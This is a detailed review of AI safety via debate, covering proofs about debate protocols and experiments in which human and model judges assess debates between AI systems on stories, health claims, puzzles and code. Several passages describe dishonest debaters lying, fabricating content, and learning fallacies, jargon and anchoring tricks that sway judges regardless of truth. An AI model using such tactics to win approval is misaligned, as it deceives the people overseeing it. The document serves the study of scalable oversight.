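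If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more, roughly T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer stays fixed however long the argument is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the full protocol works with probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out any study with a clear flaw. If she estimates that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed, the protocol leaves it out with a probability of 75%. Neither debater can be trusted to make that random draw alone, so each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the fractional part. For example,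 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the protocol leaves the study out. The result is random if at least one of the numbers is, provided that neither debater can choose a number in response to the other's. The protocol ensures this by asking isolated copies of the debaters.

This deals with the problem of simulations involving chance, because Alice no longer chooses the random events. If she misstates a probability, Bob can stop the debate, and the judge asks many people the question to see how often they agree with her.

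Tiny errors in the probabilities could still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on their effect:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in any single probability

The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With the paper's constants and K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers, because the disputed probability has to be estimated to within 1/600. The team checked a version of the proof by computer, and that version has different constants.

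If Alice's claim is true and she follows the protocol, she wins at least 60% of the time, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false and Bob follows the protocol, she wins at most 40% of the time. Repetition widens this gap, so the honest side would win the majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

Obfuscation is a problem again when the full argument is too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post from the same team, considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts from its training data. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice could instead write only the original 1,000 steps and expand the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000, but Bob may not know which step is false.

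The post explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the questions her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes himself and ask an isolated copy of Alice where the factors of the product lie. If the copy can't tell, Bob shouldn't trust Alice's claims about the original number. But for some other problems, inventing a question with a known answer is as hard as solving one. The team also had no general definition of when two questions are similar enough for the test to be fair.

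### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed what Bob has to do. In their prover-estimator protocol, he no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. A debate with d levels of claims goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely the answer is to be yes.
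2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's estimates and works out what these answers imply for the current claim. If Bob's estimates contradict each other in the direction Alice named, she can expect to gain.
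5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters repeat the process. At the last level, the protocol uses a person's judgement in place of Bob's estimates.

Alice's reward at level k is

ρ⁻ᵏ × s × (m − p)

and Bob's is the negative of this. Here p is Bob's estimate for the current claim, and m is 1 if the drawn answers imply that the claim is true and 0 if they don't. Alice sets s to +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" or 0 for "about right". The levels count down from d to 0, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each time. Alice also gets a small opening reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

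In the 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw, Alice splits the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps, then one block into ten groups of ten, then one group into single steps. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He considers all steps equally suspicious, so he gives each block a 90% chance of being sound, each group 99% and each step 99.9%. These estimates fit together, so Alice can't expect to gain from any inconsistency.

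At the last level, she can say that 99.9% is too low for the step she picked. She gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. This averages to exactly 0, so she no longer gains anything from the hidden flaw, although Bob never found it.

If Alice's argument is robust enough, a dishonest Bob can't keep his estimates both false and consistent at every level of subclaims. She keeps choosing the subclaim on which he is most wrong, until either he corrects himself, which makes his estimates inconsistent, or the human judge rules on the subclaim. Because the stakes rise as the debate goes on, what Alice gains at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

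### The theorem and its stability condition

The theorem has one part for each debater:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob.
- Whatever Alice does, some Bob with not much more computing power can hold her average payoff to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power.

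With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can expect a score of about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. If she gives the right answer to only half the questions, Bob can limit her expected score to about 0.002. She does best by being right as often as possible.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't cause a much larger error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, in whatever combination, the conclusion must satisfy

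Pr(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

For an argument that rests on what most of 99 studies found, ρ depends on how close the vote is:

| Argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support a drug | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 99 steps, all of them necessary | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

In each row, ρ is the number of subclaims that support the conclusion divided by the number that would have to be false. A mathematical proof fails the condition for any small ρ. Suppose the 1,000-step argument is sound and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. His estimates are still consistent, and Alice can only prove at the end that he should have said 100% instead of 99.9%. She earns 0.001, compared with the 0.004 she would have earned with a stable argument. Raising ρ to 10 would restore the guarantee,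 because Alice splits each claim into ten, but the protocol would then have no advantage over checking steps at random.

If the only honest argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer error, and point out that developers would notice it because Alice's average payoff would stay below the known threshold.

The first version of the paper defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version, which uses the definition above.

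The theorem also gives little guidance on how to train Bob. Its proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by adjusting his estimates until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth, but each adjustment uses the right answers, which nobody has. The bound on his computing power contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Training would have to find a good Bob by another method that uses much less computation.

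In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, to play both roles on reading comprehension questions. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than the model's size. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because they used only this model, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also trained Bob to match answers from a stronger model instead of giving him the negative of Alice's reward. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to get working, but it doesn't test the theorem.

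### How often honest arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, argue that a debater with enough independent evidence for an argument's basic claims can make the argument stable. They prove this for the original definition of stability. It remains open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge can tell that it is independent.

In a comment on that post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She had always been asking how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both doesn't answer that. She allowed that obfuscation might be rare in practice, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she expected that some knowledge, such as how to translate a language learned without any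 paired translations, would have no compact, stable argument behind it.

Li and colleagues showed in October 2026 how much protocols of this kind can achieve. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last claim. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or even estimate how likely each is to be false.

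If Alice's original answer is wrong, each debate has a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ of exposing her. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing her. If she splits each claim into 99, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 final claims. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, so a single loss shows that something is wrong.

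Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but can't use any knowledge of how they arrive at their answers. To be right with probability 1 − ε whether the argument is sound or flawed, Bob and the judge together must check at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

final claims. For the 1,000-step argument, split into tens over three levels, ρᵈ is 1,000. Being right 95% of the time therefore takes at least 900 checks.

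Getting around this limit requires more than people's answers. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the claims that need human judgement. Li and colleagues wonder whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes hopes for a protocol that recognises when debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch of an argument contains a flaw, as a mathematician can often quickly see that a proposed lemma is false even if the full proof would run to thousands of steps. With such a protocol, the judge could trust a long argument on that subject when the opponent finds nothing wrong with it, but nobody has yet found a way to establish that the opponent would have noticed a flaw.

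## Experiments in which people judge debates

Verdicts are useful as a reward only if they favour the right side often enough. Researchers test this by holding debates on questions they know the answers to and measuring judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, judge accuracy is also the average reward for defending the right answer. At 50% accuracy, a debater does equally well defending a right or a wrong answer.

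Judges' average accuracy doesn't show whether their errors are scattered or shared, which matters most for training. Scattered errors cancel out over many debates, but if all judges are wrong about the same questions, training teaches the AI the wrong answers to them. Most experiments had only a few people judge each question, so they can't distinguish these cases.

Researchers also need judges who know less than the debaters, since developers would use debate on systems that know more than the developers do. But the researchers still need a way to check whether the verdict was right. They usually manage this by hiding a text from the judge. The debaters read a story and the judge sees only what they quote from it, while the researchers can check the answer in the full text. This imitates a gap in knowledge but not in reasoning, because the judge could understand any page of the story if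 a debater showed it. A few quotations can settle most questions, so these debates rarely involve long arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate.

### From cat or dog to short stories

The earliest test with people was a game on a website that Irving and colleagues built in 2018. Two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and a judge who couldn't see it had to decide which it was. One debater told the truth and the other lied. They argued in ordinary language, and each could reveal one pixel per debate but could not lie about it. The team played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play. They left a proper experiment to others, and conceded that someone could accept that debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

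The first formal results were less encouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset that later studies also used. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The team then asked 194 crowdworkers to choose between two answers, with the whole story on screen but only 90 seconds to use it.

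The workers answered some questions with only the story, some with the story and extracts, and the rest with the story, extracts and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and extracts. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable because half of the arguments defended a wrong answer.

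The writers had worked independently, so neither argument replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments. The team kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgement, again with the story on screen. Judges who saw only the story and extracts chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the team changed the scoring to discourage guessing, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments.

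In both studies, reading the arguments took time that judges could have spent searching the story. The null results are therefore evidence against debate as an aid for people who can check an answer themselves, but only weak evidence about whether it helps judges who can't.

### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge see the story at all. They also wanted skilled debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. The participants took turns as debaters and judges.

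In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. If p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was

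log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who assigned 80% probability to the right answer after continuing the debate twice would score −0.42. The small penalty for each extra round discouraged judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

The team compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argued unopposed for one answer. The consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The judge knew this and could question the consultant for as long as seemed worthwhile. Consultants could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge had as much to read in both formats.

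| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The scores are low because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1, and judges did better than that only in debates between people.

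The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did (3.5% against 5.8%), so judges can't have done better because they saw more evidence. The advantage more likely came from having an opponent. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the dishonest debater's opponent would have been eager to quote that evidence.

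The experiments with GPT-4 showed no such pattern. Judges did well in its consultancies because its lies were easy to recognize. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. People who acted as dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

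Judges in this study had to work out which answer was correct. Irving and colleagues had suggested punishing any debater caught misleading the judge, but Michael's team thought this too strict for debaters who make honest mistakes. The judges developed a similar norm anyway and usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. At least one debater defending the right answer still lied, thinking it would help.

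Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. An ordinary chatbot is wrong much less than half the time. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), other ways of assisting human judges had no overall advantage over letting them consult a highly accurate model freely. So if debate beats consultancy, an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest expert, but debate may still be no better than asking a mostly honest one.

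### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, language models did much better as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY stories and consultancy, as Michael's team had, but put more work into the debaters. They tuned GPT-4-Turbo's prompts and used best-of-N sampling, in which the debater wrote 16 versions of each argument and another model, which couldn't see the story, picked the one it expected the judge to find most persuasive. Best-of-N approximates training but takes less compute. It also favours whatever persuades the judge, but it doesn't change the debater's weights.

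The human judges practised for five weeks. The team kept 21 of 30 recruits, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. It didn't select for accuracy, since in real use nobody would know the right answers. Each judge had 47 questions in the final test, and the team gave no feedback during it, to limit how much the judges learned.

| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Judge models |
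|---|---|---|
| None, only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the story get at least 89% of these questions right, so debate almost made up for not seeing it. Judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished transcript. This is convenient for training, because reading a transcript takes less of a person's time. Accuracy rose to 94% when the team kept only the 65% of questions on which the judge was at least 75% sure. Developers could also base rewards only on confident verdicts, but the debaters would then learn least from the questions people find hardest.

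The title refers to an experiment with judge models. The team held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of best-of-N and similar methods. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a greater advantage when defending the right answer. Judge accuracy therefore rose with persuasiveness when debaters faced copies of themselves, but it fell with persuasiveness in consultancy. This supports the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least in debates about short stories.

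Two features of the experiment may have made lying harder. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. The team reduced this by rewriting the prompts and choosing tempting wrong answers, but a model without that tendency might lie better. The debaters also had a tool that marked exact quotations as verified. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot. Judge models were less accurate when debaters argued without quotations. They were most accurate when debaters gave only quotations, which matches the benefit that Parrish and colleagues found from extracts alone.

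### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about Covid-19 because people already have strong views on it, unlike a science fiction story they haven't read. Researchers screened 650 candidates and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave an answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite, and then answered again. Each format had 448 sessions.

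| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views because consultancy made those judges less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the consultant defended the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end. Having an opponent argue the other side made such switches less common. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

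Judges' stated confidence also matched the outcomes better after debates than after consultancies, though still not well. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25.

The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so judges' general opinions of the pandemic had little influence on how accurately they judged these claims. The experiment is therefore a mild test of belief bias. A stricter test would need claims on which a false general belief leads people to the wrong answer.

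### A false belief to overcome

Carro and colleagues built such a test in a paper published in October 2026 and accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The debates covered ten developments in science and technology that many people haven't heard of, with ten specific questions on each.

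One topic was supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, that such aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements about US policy in the 1970s. The true one was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks no such aircraft exist will naturally prefer the false one.

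Accuracy started below chance because about half of the judges held the false general belief, which pointed them to the wrong answer. The researchers had balanced the sample this way and had written each false statement to fit the belief.

| General belief before the debate | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
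| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Training a system on such verdicts would reward it for making people more confident without making them more accurate.

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but other parts of the result are less certain. With 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may be no better than guessing. The nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance, because the groups were small. People with a false general belief started at 20% in the debate group, but at 31% and 38% in two other groups at the same stage. Some of that low start was probably bad luck, so accuracy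 would probably have risen somewhat if the researchers had simply asked again without a debate.

The debaters also had no way to prove their claims. In the supersonic debate, one copy of Claude said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other insisted that nobody had built an aircraft that could do this reliably, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so unless a judge had already heard of Concorde, they had to decide which copy sounded more believable.

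Judge models responded differently to the same debates. Most started with high accuracy, probably because their training data included the facts. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to these changes in accuracy. The larger models all still finished with far higher accuracy than the human judges.

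The team also instructed judge models to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the team told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

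Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. During training, a judge model can therefore be accurate without relying much on the debate, because it rewards the answers it already believed. Its accuracy is then weak evidence of how well it would judge questions beyond its knowledge.

Similar accuracy also doesn't make a judge model a good substitute for people. In the Covid-19 experiment, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did (69.8% against 70.1%), but it reached the same verdict as the person in only 67.9% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree 58% of the time.

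### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the judge could not see | Debaters | Judges' practice | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Nothing, but five minutes to read | Hired writers | Selected in a pilot | 72% | 75% with extracts only |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Mostly student debaters | Feedback after every debate | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
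| Khan and colleagues | The story | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Five weeks, then no feedback | 88% | 78% with a consultant |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Sources the debaters cited | GPT-4o | About nine debates each | 70% | 60% with a consultant |
| Carro and colleagues | No hidden text | Claude Opus 4.5 | One debate each | 58% | 49% with a consultant |

Hiding the text from judges makes debate look better for two reasons. Judges start close to guessing, so they have a lot to gain, and debaters can prove what they say by quoting. Debate improved accuracy least where the judge already had the text, and final accuracy was lowest where nobody could quote anything. Many of the questions developers want to use debate for resemble the case with nothing to quote. For instance, there is no text a debater could quote to prove that a research plan will work.

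More skilled debaters seem to help judges when the debaters can cite evidence. Adding an opponent did not make judges more accurate with GPT-4 in 2023, but it did with student debaters and with GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than either model, yet the people who judged its debates were the least accurate in the table. A debater's skill helps the honest side only if the judge can recognise what the debater has found.

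The two highest accuracies came from judges with weeks or months of practice. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after each debate to see how debate works once people have learned to judge it. Developers can't give this feedback on questions they can't answer, but they could first train judges on questions with known answers, as Khan and colleagues did. Nobody has varied the amount of practice while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear how much practice contributes. The crowdworkers in the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues also got immediate feedback, and they improved by only about four points, whether or not they saw arguments.

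### Arguments that have not been optimised against people

In all these experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend and did not use the verdicts to train any debater. They therefore measured how well people judge the arguments that existing debaters make. Debate training would use the verdicts to change how debaters argue, so anything that sways judges would become more common.

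Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for tricks that a debater could learn. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, which the judges hadn't read. They rewrote one side's later statements to add logical fallacies, jargon, length, or an opening point meant to influence how judges read the rest. They did this for the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, and kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six judge models towards the manipulated side. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

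The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Each of the four types moved verdicts by 7 to 11 points, though none of these effects was significant by itself. Under a win-or-loss reward, a debater that learned these tricks could raise its average reward by about 0.09 per debate, even if it never became better at finding the truth.

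That figure is for tricks that no opponent answered, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's statements and left the other side's unchanged. Debate relies on opponents to point out fallacies and ask what jargon means, and there is some sign that this would work. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only 30% of judges noticed the manipulation without help.

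Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed for each story and there were only four stories, so the gap may partly reflect which cases were easier to solve. Judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Instructions about what to look for might therefore help, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

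Liu's team chose the tricks from a list of known biases, whereas training would reinforce whatever won, including things no psychologist has named. The closest any of these experiments came to this was best-of-16, which picks from arguments the model would have written anyway, using another model's prediction of what persuades. Going further with human judges takes a lot of time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human verdicts, counting practice rounds, which took over a thousand hours. Arnesen and colleagues needed more verdicts than that for a single training iteration, and got them from a judge model.

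Michael and colleagues raise the same worry about their own debaters. Students arguing for the wrong answer may have lost because it was hard to defend, or because they gave up too early on a lie that would have worked. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, since someone would have to think of the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues conclude that finding out would probably require AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win.

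## Experiments with model judges in which no debater is trained

Researchers can easily imitate a gap in ability between judge and debaters by having a small language model judge debates between larger ones. They use problems whose answers they know but the small model often can't work out, and hope that a person judging a far more capable AI is in roughly the small model's position. Most of the experiments with people instead hid a text from the judge, which doesn't imitate a judge who can read everything and still miss the flaw.

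These tests are also cheap because they need no human judges. In one of the 2026 experiments below, a full debate and its verdict cost about 6 cents with mid-sized open models and $1.55 with Claude Opus. A team can therefore try many formats and judges before paying for human judges or a training run.

Model judges imitate human judges imperfectly. Carro and colleagues found that debates made people more accurate but did little for most weaker judge models, so a null result with a model judge doesn't rule out a benefit for people.

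### Six pixels and a fixed classifier

The earliest such experiment, from 2018, used handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained one image classifier to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of its strokes, and another to do so from four. They froze both classifiers and used them as judges. The debaters argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, and the debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

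The debaters chose pixels by tree search, not with a trained model. The search plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. With 10,000 such trials per move and full access to the judge, it approximates optimal play. The experiment therefore tests what the verdict rewards once training has succeeded, but doesn't test whether training would succeed.

One debater was always honest. When the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

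| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar can change digit | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest debater more than two extra pixels did. It also made turn order less important. With six pixels, the honest debater gained 14 points by moving second if the liar could change digits, but only three if the liar had committed.

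Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke, so the honest one couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a line. The comparison with random pixels slightly overstates the benefit of debate, since an honest helper with no opponent would have chosen better pixels than random selection did.

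### Debate compared with no help at all

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested untrained debaters on nine tasks, two years before Kenton and colleagues reported training debaters on verdicts. The experiments used 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B, all now long out of date.

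The team also had each judge answer the questions alone. This is a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy is, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Type of task | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Debate better | Debate better, except with Gemma 7B |
| Nothing hidden (mathematics, logic, science and others) | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse with the other two |
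| Questions with images | Debate better | No clear difference |

On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it read the article directly. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges are the most informative, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as capable as itself. Debate helped those two judges slightly or not at all.

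The team suspects that the judges had little practice at judging debates, because developers tune models to answer questions and few users ask them to referee an argument. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

A second analysis, closer to what training would need, used only the sessions in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, happened to be defending the answer it would have given anyway. These answers were right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Judges were much better at rejecting the wrong ones after a debate than after a consultancy, but somewhat worse at accepting the right ones. Overall accuracy was often similar, though it was higher with consultancy on the hidden articles.

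A judge must reject wrong answers for its reward to be informative, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it does. If 84% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 84% accurate, but it gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing.

Kenton and colleagues called two other results mildly negative signs for debate training. Judges did no better after three turns than after one. Letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts made them win more often but didn't clearly make the judges more accurate.

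### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, examines when debate helps. A proposer wrote its own solution to a problem, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Both then made further speeches, and a judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. The team used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

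The team measured macro-F1 to avoid rewarding judges that agree with everything. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", F1 combines how often the verdict is right with the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

In the table, each pair of percentages gives consultancy first and debate second. Errors and endorsements are shares of all questions.

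| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers endorsed | Correct verdicts with real checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 19.5%, 12.1% | 16.0%, 8.7% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 19.2%, 8.3% | 18.3%, 8.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 30.3%, 19.3% | 27.7%, 18.5% | 100%, 100% |
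| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 18.1%, 16.9% | 13.5%, 13.5% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 23.6%, 22.4% | 13.3%, 14.9% | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairings, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. The last two changes could be due to chance, though the samples were too small to rule out a gain of three to five points. On the two Qwen pairings, adding a second consultant instead of a critic brought no clear gain for the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

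The team proposes that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution. This was true of the first three pairings but not of the other two. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The last column of the table shows how often judges checked the claims, according to another model that reviewed the transcripts. No person has yet spot-checked that review.

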